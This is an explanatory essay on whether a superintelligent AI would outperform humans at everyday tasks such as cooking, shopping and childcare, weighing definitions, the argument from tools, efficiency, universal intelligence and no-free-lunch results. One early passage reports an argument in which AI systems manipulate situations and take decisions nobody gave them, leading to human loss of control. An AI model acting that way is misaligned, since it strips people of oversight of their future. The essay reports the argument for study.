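# Would a superintelligent system do better than humans at everyday tasks? The argument from definition and the argument from tools

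## The claim and the two arguments for it

Researchers use the word "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, meaning kinds of tasks that consist mainly of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual sense in a 2014 book, and later writers have varied his wording. Most of them mean a machine, so the term is commonly abbreviated as ASI, for artificial superintelligence.

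No superintelligent system exists. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe current AI models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match an ordinary person at every kind of task. Their examples of what people have achieved with these models include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Critics who think worry about superintelligence is misplaced agree that it does not exist, and Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, uses this as an argument against trying to ban it in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026).

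Some people now use "superintelligence" more loosely, as a new name for AI. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that all US documents would from then on call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, pointed out that the word already meant intelligence beyond human capabilities, and that it was unclear whether the president had meant to invoke that sense. According to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX also replaced "AI" with "super" labels on their third-quarter earnings calls. Renaming a chatbot does not make it more capable, and arguments about risk concern the older sense.

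That older sense also describes something companies are trying to build. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), Microsoft's head of AI, starts from the common picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match humans at all tasks, and places superintelligence far beyond that. In Asia Times, a scientist who signed a public call in October 2025 to stop superintelligence research said the companies aim to build systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, "not merely smarter tools".

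Writers on catastrophic risk care about the "all" because many of their arguments depend on it. If machines beat people at only some tasks, people might keep doing the rest, and so keep some control over what happens. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (AI Impacts, 2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, lays out one such argument. In this argument, AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, so people hand them most decisions wherever competence matters. The systems also make decisions nobody gave them, because their better judgement lets them manipulate situations. Humans then lose control of the future, and it turns out badly by human values. Grace and her colleagues also give the counterargument that people already own software far superior to themselves, and owning it does not generally seem to disempower them.

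Other risk arguments rely on a weaker claim. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum post, assumes a system that is only slightly, but consistently, better than people at most things, rather than at everything. Readers often cannot tell which of these two claims a writer means by "smarter than us".

The claim that a superintelligent system would do better than humans at everything sounds oddest when applied to everyday tasks. Someone may readily believe that a future machine would out-think every living physicist and still doubt that it would be better at getting a four-year-old to put on her shoes.

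### Some terms

A narrow system performs well in only one domain. Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player but can do nothing else. Beating every human in one domain is therefore not enough to make a system superintelligent. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* gives the example of a basic calculator, which far exceeds any human at arithmetic and would count as superintelligent if that were enough. Genewein and colleagues exclude two much more impressive programs for the same reason: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

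General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment, and it comes in degrees. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), narrow AI lacks the human ability to adjust to new goals and contexts, while a general system could learn almost any intellectual task that a person can do. For example, a person can usually cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, with an unfamiliar oven, for in-laws they have never met.

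An everyday task is something that most adults do without special training, such as finding one's way, shopping, cooking, tidying or minding a child. Auditing a supermarket's accounts is not an everyday task, because it requires training. Everyday tasks vary in what they require. Finding one's way takes almost nothing but information, whereas tidying a bedroom also requires arms, and minding a child requires the child's trust, among many other things.

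Whether a system is "better than humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. A robot might make a better omelette than the median adult but a worse one than a hotel's breakfast cook. Genewein and colleagues, who ask "compared to which humans?", set AGI at roughly the level of the median person and superintelligence above large groups of experts. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that "human" does not set a standard at all. Tools matter a good deal because a shopper with a phone, for example, can compare prices across a city instead of guessing.

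"Better" is also ambiguous. The AI Impacts argument allows for superiority in quality of thought, lower cost or speed, and a machine could have one of these without the others. "Better" can also mean better on average or better at every task. A household machine that beats its owner at nine chores and loses at the tenth is better on average if the nine wins outweigh the loss, but it is not better at every chore. Read literally, "better at everything" means better at every task.

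Delegation means handing a task or a decision to a tool, a system or another person while keeping the goal. In Persuasion, Kaplan gives the example of telling his self-driving Tesla to take him to the grocery store. The car drives him to the local Safeway, where he usually shops. Kaplan sets the goal, and the car handles the steering, the route and, to a small extent, the choice of shop. Some people want to delegate much more. A 2026 essay by the research group Forethought presents a case for handing consequential decisions to AI systems, on the grounds that we should expect them to decide much better than we do.

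### The two arguments in steps

People who think a superintelligence would do better than humans at everyday tasks usually have one of two reasons, and often both. One comes from the meaning of the word "superintelligence".

1. A superintelligence outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive domains.
2. Everyday tasks fall within those domains.
3. So a superintelligence would do better than humans at everyday tasks.

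Step 1 is a stipulation and needs no evidence about any machine, because a system that fell short of it would not count as superintelligent. The argument can therefore go wrong only in step 2, which is a claim about cooking, shopping and childcare, or in the inference from domains to the tasks inside them.

The argument rarely appears in this bare form. More often it works as a rule for thinking about a superior opponent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have written a book on the danger of superintelligence, state the rule in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the site If Anyone Builds It. When Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, makes a move that looks bad to amateurs, they should look for what they have missed. A superintelligence deserves at least the same respect, because it is "by hypothesis" smart enough to work out everything that we can. If a flaw in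 its plan is obvious to us, it was obvious to the superintelligence too. Applied to cooking, the rule implies that a cook who can taste that the soup needs salt has no advantage over a system that can, by hypothesis, notice whatever she notices.

Yudkowsky and Soares set two limits. First, the respect does not mean believing in omniscience. Even very advanced aliens could not count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly, though we could not predict whether their estimate would be too high or too low. Second, they define the relation one domain at a time. It holds for Carlsen over most people at chess, and for Stockfish over Carlsen, but neither fact is evidence about who is better at making soup. Applying the rule to a superintelligence means assuming that the relation holds in nearly every domain at once, as step 1 stipulates.

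The other reason comes from experience with tools.

1. People already hand navigation, arithmetic and search to tools that do them better.
2. A superintelligence would stand to all tasks as those tools stand to theirs.
3. So a superintelligence would do better than humans at the remaining tasks as well.

Step 1 of the argument from tools is an observation that few people who own a phone will dispute. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others, uses the example of navigation apps. AI Impacts uses driving, suggesting that human control of a car may soon become rare and a disadvantage, and that the pattern may continue "across all applications of human judgment". An article by AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, uses older machines. People have built bulldozers and airplanes that are stronger and faster than they are, and the article proposes that machines can likewise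 become much more capable at general problem-solving.

The argument depends mainly on step 2, which extrapolates from a record of separate devices, each designed for one job, to a single system that does every job. The signatory in Asia Times made a similar distinction when he separated superintelligence from "merely smarter tools". His distinction does not refute step 2, which may be a fair extrapolation. But the success of separate devices, however many there are, does not establish step 2 without some further reason to expect that one system could combine all their strengths.

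People often make the two arguments together, but either can fail without the other. Someone who finds the comparison with calculators weak still has to grant that a superintelligence would be better than humans across nearly all cognitive domains, because that is what the word means. The same conclusion may also persuade someone who dislikes arguing from definitions, if they look at fifty years of software and ask which human skill comes next.

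The main objection is that general ability does not guarantee competence at every particular task. Our own need for tools shows this, since humans are the most general problem-solvers known, yet a pocket calculator is better than we are at long division.

Both sides use the example of the calculator. Defenders of the claim take it as a sample of what machines will do in every area. *The Relativity of AGI* instead treats human failure at large-scale arithmetic as evidence that people were never general in any strict sense, only well adapted to a narrow range of tasks set by their surroundings and culture. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also doubt that humans are truly general, and argue that AI developers should stop striving for generality and pursue superhuman performance through specialisation. Their preferred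 system could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. But a system that can learn a task is not necessarily better at it already, and it is unclear whether "important" tasks include everyday chores such as washing up.

### Could, would and must

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Take the omelette again, and imagine a system that outclasses every laboratory on Earth.

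Whether a superintelligent system could make a better omelette than a person depends on whether there is headroom, meaning a gap between the best omelette a human has made and the best possible one, and on whether a machine could close any of that gap. AISafety.info's case for superhuman thinking is largely an argument about this kind of possibility. The birth canal limits the size of a human head, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Signals can travel through a computer millions of times faster than through a brain. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so there is no particular reason to expect that it stopped near the best possible design. These are reasons to think that thought in general can exceed the human level, but they don't show how much better an omelette can get.

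A superintelligent system capable of making a better breakfast than a human might still not make one. Its makers may never have trained it to cook or given it arms, running it may cost more than the breakfast is worth, or nobody may ask it to cook. Kaplan expects that even a superintelligent AI would do nothing but wait for input. If he is right, what such a system would do depends heavily on what people tell it to do.

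If a supposedly superintelligent system burns an omelette, we can conclude either that it was not superintelligent or that superintelligent systems sometimes burn omelettes. The choice depends on how we define superintelligence and on whether great general ability necessarily brings every particular skill with it, including making a better omelette than a human does.

If a superintelligent system must do better than humans at everyday tasks, then it would, and if it would, then it could. But showing that it could do better doesn't show that it would, and showing that it would doesn't show that it must. The claims also require different evidence. If an undoubtedly superintelligent system burned a single omelette, that would refute the claim that it must do better but barely weaken the claim that it could. A single superb omelette would establish that it could do better, but wouldn't prove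 anything about the next task.

Both of the numbered arguments conclude with "would", which makes it easy to confuse claims of different strength. The argument from definition, if it works, shows that a superintelligent system must do better, because that is part of what the word means. The argument from tools starts from what machines have done so far, and it needs an assumption about future systems to reach "would". AISafety.info's article shifts from "can" to "would". It says that machines "can eventually become" much more capable than people at general problem-solving, and a few paragraphs later that an advanced system "would hugely outperform us in many important domains". The domains it names are science, engineering, economic and military strategy, and persuasion, but not housework.

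## What the definition of superintelligence settles

Writers have defined superintelligence in several ways since 1965, and only some of these definitions imply that a superintelligence must be better than people at shopping.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote one of the earliest definitions of superintelligence. His "ultraintelligent machine" is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good had to choose how many tasks the machine must do better than people (all), what kind of tasks (intellectual), which people it must beat (even the cleverest), and by how much ("far"). Later writers have had to make the same four choices. If planning meals is an intellectual activity, Good's machine would be much better than anyone at planning a week's meals on a tight budget, but it would not necessarily be better at kneading dough.

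Under Bostrom's looser 2014 definition, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows exceptions, and "of interest" doesn't specify which domains count. A reader with science and military strategy in mind may not think to include everyday tasks such as putting shoes on a child.

Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Superintelligent*, last updated in 2016, again uses a definition that covers all cognitive domains. He grades performance within a domain, meaning a class of problems, on five levels. A "weakly superhuman" system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. A "strongly superhuman" system beats every human by a significant margin, and an "optimal" one performs as well as possible. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Including "optimal" allows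 for tasks such as tic-tac-toe, where even perfect play cannot beat a careful child. Good's definition made no such allowance, so on a literal reading no machine could qualify, because nothing can far surpass a person at adding two and two.

In October 2025, scientists and public figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this demand. The demand does not define superintelligence. The Asia Times signatory's definition, which covers essentially all cognitive tasks, is close to Bostrom's but refers to tasks instead of domains.

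Genewein and colleagues set the highest human standard, the performance of large groups of experts, and apply it to virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably outperform this group and work perhaps ten times faster. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people perform better with better tools, and people allowed to build a superintelligence first could then match the system at any task.

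This standard suits a problem such as designing a drug. It is harder to apply to a bedtime story, since it is unclear how ten thousand experts would use the ten years, and telling the story ten times faster would not make it better for the child. It is also unclear whether physical chores count. Mopping a floor is certainly a "human activity", but Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts about robotics out of their report.

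They considered another definition, under which a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its general performance. They rejected it partly because it encourages people to overlook that somebody would still have to use the system to produce things humans find worthwhile.

The strongest wording is in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), which proposes a way of grading AI systems and, in passing, glosses "superintelligent" as "better than humans at any task". This wording omits the qualifiers "virtually" and "cognitive", and one of the ten abilities on the scale is acting through a body. A superintelligence in this sense would therefore also have to be better than humans at physical tasks such as kneading dough.

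### A definition in a bill

The weakest wording comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the American legislators Sanders and Casar of the bill they introduced in September 2026. The summary applies the term to any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. A system that only matched people at a broad range of tasks and did worse at all the others would count.

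In their summary, a system also qualifies as a superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it does at anything else. This makes sense in a law meant to prevent a disaster, but it has almost no bearing on whether the system is better than humans at everyday tasks such as shopping. The Associated Press report on the day of the bill's unveiling, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), paraphrased the first part of the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Under that wording, matching humans is not enough, though it is even less clear how many tasks the system must do better.

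The table lists the choices, and its last column gives the answer for one everyday task picked in advance, such as planning the week's meals.

| Definition | How many | What kind | Better than whom | By what margin | Must it win at the chosen task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | All | Intellectual activities | The cleverest person | "Far" | Yes, if the task is intellectual |
| Bostrom (2014) | Virtually all | Cognitive, in domains "of interest" | Humans, unspecified | "Greatly" | No |
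| Yudkowsky | All | Cognitive domains | All humans | Significant, unless already optimal | Only if the task is a domain of its own, and a tie at the optimum is allowed |
| Signatory in Asia Times | Essentially all | Cognitive tasks | All humans | Significant | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all | Tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of experts | Reliably better, about ten times faster | No |
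| Chojecki | All | Any | Humans, unspecified | None given | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar | A broad range | Cognitive | Humans, unspecified | None, a tie is enough | No |

The answer in Yudkowsky's row is complicated because his definition refers to domains, and a domain contains many tasks. A system could be better than every human at shopping as a whole and still be worse at choosing a melon. If choosing melons is a domain of its own, the definition rules this out. So "all domains" becomes a stronger requirement as domains are divided more finely, and there is no agreed way to divide them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit a similar problem with generality. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on their book's website, they call one mind more general than another if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they have no way to quantify environments that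 would make this a formal definition.

The comparison with "all humans" is also more demanding for everyday tasks than for scientific research, because the best human at an everyday task may be someone who has practised that exact task. The same page describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Beth will be better at driving almost everywhere, but Alice may well be faster on the routes she has memorised. To beat all humans at getting from Alice's house to the hardware store, a machine has to beat Alice. Similarly, the person who is best at getting a particular four-year-old to bed is probably one of her parents, and a machine would have to do better than that parent.

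### Which ten tasks?

Five of the seven definitions do not guarantee that a superintelligence would beat humans at the chosen task, three of them because they use a phrase like "virtually all". If "virtually all" means 99%, a system could lose to humans at any ten tasks on a list of 1,000 and still qualify as a superintelligence.

Now suppose that fifty of the 1,000 tasks are everyday ones. Even if all ten losses fall among them, the system still does better than humans at forty. So the definition guarantees that the system would be better at most of these everyday tasks, but not that it would be better at cooking or any other task named in advance. If "virtually all" means 95%, even the guarantee about most everyday tasks disappears, because the fifty tasks the system may lose could be the fifty everyday ones.

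If the system loses only one task in a hundred and the losses fall at random, a loss at any given task is unlikely, but the chance that it loses none of the fifty everyday tasks is still only about 60%. There is little reason to expect the losses to fall at random, however. Tasks that require hands resemble one another, as do tasks that require a child's trust, so a system that fails at one is more likely to fail at others of the same kind. Genewein and colleagues themselves expect that the abilities of real systems may be uneven compared with those of humans.

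The result also depends on who writes the list. Someone might enter every branch of mathematics separately but "looking after a child" as a single item, which would make childcare one-thousandth of the total. A system could then be hopeless with children and use up only one of its ten permitted failures.

### From the word to a machine

Even the strongest definition, however it is worded, cannot establish that anything meets it. Suppose a town defines a "supercook" as someone who makes every dish better than any other cook. It follows that a supercook makes the best omelette in town, but not that the town has a supercook, or that the new chef at the hotel is one or will become one with practice.

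A brilliant system that keeps buying the wrong nappies presents the same choice as the burnt omelette. It is not a superintelligence by Chojecki's wording, but it may still be one by Bostrom's, because shopping may fall under the exceptions. Failed shopping trips cannot refute either definition, because neither is a prediction about how any particular machine would shop.

Chojecki proves that an AI agent at a certain level of his scale will eventually reach the level he associates with superintelligence if it improves itself fast enough. Whether an actual agent meets that condition is an empirical question that the proof does not settle. Somebody would have to measure how fast the agent improves and show that it will go on improving at that rate.

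The mistake is easy to make because people can certify a system under a weaker definition and then draw conclusions that require a stronger one. A company might announce a superintelligence based on its performance in mathematics and software. Readers who remember that superintelligence is defined as being better than humans at "all" tasks might then conclude that the system is better at looking after children, although nobody has tested it with a child.

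Something similar already happens with AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves unstated which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort it refers to. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under definitions based on performance. It failed under three other kinds, including those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it couldn't be judged under the economic kind without evidence about the replacement of workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and newer systems might score differently. But the definitions led to different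 results without any dispute about what the systems could do, so better systems will not necessarily end the disagreement.

The label "superintelligence" has the same problem. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the US standards agency last revised on 30 September 2026, now describes the agency's work on AI testing and standards as "super intelligence efforts". The Sanders and Casar bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the capacity to automate AI research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the ban would cover current models as the sponsors themselves describe them. If so, a law against superintelligence could ban a system that is still worse than people at everyday tasks such as packing a suitcase.

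### Mistakes that nobody can predict

Yudkowsky also holds in his entry that a superintelligence should be efficient relative to humans, in two senses. This idea might still support the claim about everyday tasks, because it does not require the system to be right every time.

One sense concerns beliefs. A system is epistemically efficient relative to humans if no person or group can tell in advance which way its estimates will be wrong. For example, its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun may be wrong, but no one could predict whether it is too high or too low. Yudkowsky compares this to the stock market. Microsoft's share price may be wrong, but someone without private information cannot predict that it will rise by 20% over the next six months.

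The other sense concerns plans, and it gives the rule about Carlsen's odd-looking chess moves a more exact form. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to humans if no human can think of a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one it follows. Yudkowsky puts this in terms of a utility function U, which measures how well an outcome meets those goals. Say that an observer expects the system to follow plan π₀, and then notices another plan, π₁, with a higher expected utility:

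E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁]

The observer should then stop predicting that the system will follow π₀, but should not predict π₁ instead, because there may be an even better plan that no human has thought of. If a neighbour expects a superintelligent shopping assistant to visit three shops, and then realises that one shop stocks everything at the same price, the neighbour should assume that the assistant has realised it too.

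An efficient system can still burn one omelette through bad luck. But if a system burns every omelette in the same way, anyone watching can predict that the next one will burn and suggest turning down the heat, so the system is not efficient at making omelettes. Efficiency is a useful test because it separates bad luck from a weakness that a person could exploit or correct.

But efficiency is a weaker claim than superiority. Even if nobody can name a better plan than the system's, people may have one that is just as good. For example, a shopper with six items to buy and only one shop in the village may already be doing as well as anyone could.

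A more serious difficulty is that the comparison with the stock market excludes private information, which everyday life is full of. A father knows that his daughter had a nightmare and will want the light on, or that his mother-in-law says she likes coriander but leaves it on the plate. If a system orders coriander for her, he could have predicted the mistake, much as a company insider can sometimes predict a share price.

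A defender can answer that an efficient system would know that it lacked this information and would ask. Humans can think of the plan "ask the father first", so an efficient system would already have considered it. This is a good answer, and it may be enough for many tasks. But the system then depends on the father for part of the skill, and he may be unwilling to answer or unaware of what he knows. For example, parents often can't explain how they tell a tired cry from a hungry one.

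Instrumental efficiency is also relative to the system's own goals and the means it has. If its goal is to finish the shopping quickly, it may efficiently bring home bruised apples. A customer can easily name a plan that would get better apples, but that plan would not serve the system's goal better. A system with a clumsy gripper may choose the best plan the gripper allows and still fold a shirt worse than a teenager does.

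If a system is efficient and has the same information, goals and means as a person making an everyday decision, the person cannot expect to do better by overruling it. This is most of what defenders of the claim want. But efficiency is part of what Yudkowsky means by "superintelligent", so the definition cannot show that a real machine is efficient. Someone who wants to rely on a machine in a particular kitchen first has to find out whether the people there can predict its mistakes.

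## Why a high general score does not settle each task

Instead of listing domains, we could measure general intelligence as a single quantity and call a system superintelligent if it scores far above any human. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the best-known measure of this kind. They turn the idea of reaching goals in many kinds of environment into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

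Here π is the agent, which is anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far, such as a person or a program. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.

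K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count far more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The weighted sum, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

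The formula is in effect a weighted average, so an agent with a higher score can still do worse at a particular task. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a basic learning program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue would win at chess, but it can only play chess, so the basic program has the higher universal intelligence because it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere.

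An agent with the highest possible score can still fail at some tasks. The top scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent whose calculations no computer could carry out. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent has a higher weighted average, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Legg and Hutter give an example of how an intelligent choice can go wrong. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. He hands over the note if the player says yes and pockets it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has settled on yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

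According to Legg and Hutter, an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Here, "simple" means that a short program can describe the environment, which is not true of everyday environments. Pouring a glass of milk is easy, but a program that described the kitchen, the carton and the thirsty child would be long. Even if 1,000 bits were enough to describe a particular kitchen, its weight in the score would be 2^(−1000), or about 1 divided by a 1 followed by 301 zeros. An agent that failed completely in that kitchen would lose at most that much from its score.

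Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable, so in practice people average results over a list of tasks they have chosen. Suppose a person scores 0.6 on each of ten household tasks, and a system scores 0.95 on nine of them but only 0.1 on the tenth, comforting a crying child. The system's average is 0.865 and the person's is 0.6, but the person is still much better at comforting the child.

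For the average alone to guarantee that the system beat the person at all ten tasks, it would have to be above 0.96. A system with perfect scores on nine tasks and 0.6 on the tenth averages 0.96 but only ties with the person on the tenth. With 1,000 tasks, the average would have to be above 0.9996. A longer list makes the score more general but a weaker guarantee about any one task.

### No free lunch

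Some researchers cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s, to argue that every system must be bad at something. Goldfeder and colleagues summarize the theorem as the claim that no general-purpose learning algorithm works best for every problem. More exactly, if every possible problem counts equally, all learning algorithms do equally well, on average, at predicting cases they have not yet seen.

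For example, a father offers his daughter milk on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she says yes or no each time. A learner hears Monday's answer and has to guess Tuesday's. There are four possible pairs of answers and only four fixed rules for guessing.

| Answers on Monday and Tuesday | Guess the same as Monday | Guess the opposite of Monday | Always guess yes | Always guess no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
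| Yes, yes | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Yes, no | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| No, yes | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| No, no | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Every rule is right in exactly two of the four worlds. Being cleverer does not help, because whatever the daughter says on Monday, both answers remain possible on Tuesday, and any rule has to pick one.

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University and Mila, used the theorem to argue against AGI in a podcast interview. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the argument at length in *Response to Blake Richards*. Richards argued that any learning algorithm must be bad at some things or mediocre at everything, so a system that is "literally good at anything" cannot exist. He then conceded that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones nobody wants done. For the tasks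 people do care about, he had no proof but suspected that no single system will ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat with you about your grandmother's latest visit.

That concession greatly weakens the theorem, because our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. If real children repeat Monday's answer on Tuesday 90% of the time, guessing "same as Monday" is right 90% of the time and guessing the opposite is right only 10% of the time. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the theorem in a similar way. It gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones, so some agents can score higher than others.

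The theorem also applies to people. Averaged over all possible worlds, a father's guesses about his daughter are no better than coin flips. So the theorem cannot show that fathers have an advantage over machines in our world. It does imply that a system which predicts better than we do in some worlds must do worse in others, but past experience may be useless in all of those others.

Byrnes objects for a different reason. He thinks Richards is imagining a trained model with a fixed set of skills, whereas a truly general system would acquire the skills it lacked. It would not need to be good at folding proteins if it were good at building programs that fold them. Byrnes imagines giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the relevant scientific literature, computers, money and thirty years to work on each of Richards's tasks. Working out how to build a system that folds proteins takes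 much the same abilities as working out how to build one that directs traffic, though the tasks themselves have little in common. Byrnes uses "general" as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", which allows for exceptions. He still expects future systems to beat any human at any cognitive task.

His objection is more convincing for protein research, which can take years, than for the conversation about the grandmother's visit. That conversation happens this evening, and a cousin who was there for the visit is ready for it now.

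### General or universal?

In December 2025 two of the best-known AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said people are bad at chess because they cannot keep enough possible moves in memory. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

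Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thought it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

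LeCun is also one of Goldfeder's co-authors, and their February 2026 paper contains an answer to Hassabis. They argue that even if brains could in principle learn anything computable, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Instead of AGI, they would like developers to build what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. This system would learn to surpass people at what people do, and it could also fill gaps where people have no skill. Developers would judge it by how fast it learns new tasks instead of how many it can already do.

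Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists have an advantage, because a system with a finite amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more of them. This is a good reason to expect a dedicated route planner to plan routes better than a general system that uses the same amount of energy. It is a weaker reason to expect a person to beat a superintelligence, because people are not specialists in most of what they do at home, and a data centre has far more energy than a brain.

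For everyday tasks, LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their language suggests. Hassabis meant that a system could learn these tasks with enough time and data, and he allowed for some specialisation in any real system. A system could be general in his sense and still be worse than a mother at packing her son's school bag, because it has never had the data.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale without making arbitrary choices. Building such a scale would mean sorting all tasks into types, deciding how much each type matters, measuring performance on each and combining the results. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, might give it a very different score.

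The system's average of 0.865 across the ten household tasks weights every task equally. If comforting a crying child counts for more than about 41% of the total, and the other nine tasks share the rest, the person scores higher. Such weights might be reasonable for a nursery but not for a cleaning company.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant system", which far exceeds people in some areas and falls far below them in others. They call the intelligence of AI systems "strange", in contrast to the "familiar" intelligence of typical humans. Strange intelligence can combine superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make, even within one area. They therefore expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious to us.

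Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main reason is that AI systems work very differently from brains, so the two should make different mistakes even where they usually reach the same answers. For example, researchers can alter a photograph in ways people cannot see, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly then gets it wrong. Critics have taken this as proof that such classifiers do not really understand what they label, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments from 2019 in which the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. People also make characteristic mistakes, such as falling for optical illusions, and nobody takes these as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

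On this view, a single failure or success is a poor guide to a system's other abilities. A burnt omelette would not, by itself, count against a system's outstanding general intelligence, and a very high IQ score would not be evidence that the system can cook.

They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures. This does not follow from the difference alone. A system whose scores range from 0.65 to 0.99 is very uneven, but it still beats a person who scores 0.6 on everything. A different design is a reason to expect the system to be strong and weak at different tasks than people are, but whether its lowest scores fall below the human level depends on how high its scores are overall.

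### Do AI abilities rise together?

A very capable system is less likely to have deep gaps if its abilities rise together. If they were unrelated, its success at most tasks would be no guide to the next one. Researchers can test whether abilities rise together with factor analysis and related methods, which psychologists have long used on human intelligence tests. They take a table of scores with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark (a standard test), then calculate how much of the variance (a measure of how much the scores vary) a single number per model can explain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one such factor typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance on human tests.

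For AI models the share is often higher. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79% across twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies, one of which found 65.6%, although another divided ability into several factors. The lowest figure, about half, comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied set of benchmarks, including games and video. Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it was still 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, such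 as mathematics and coding.

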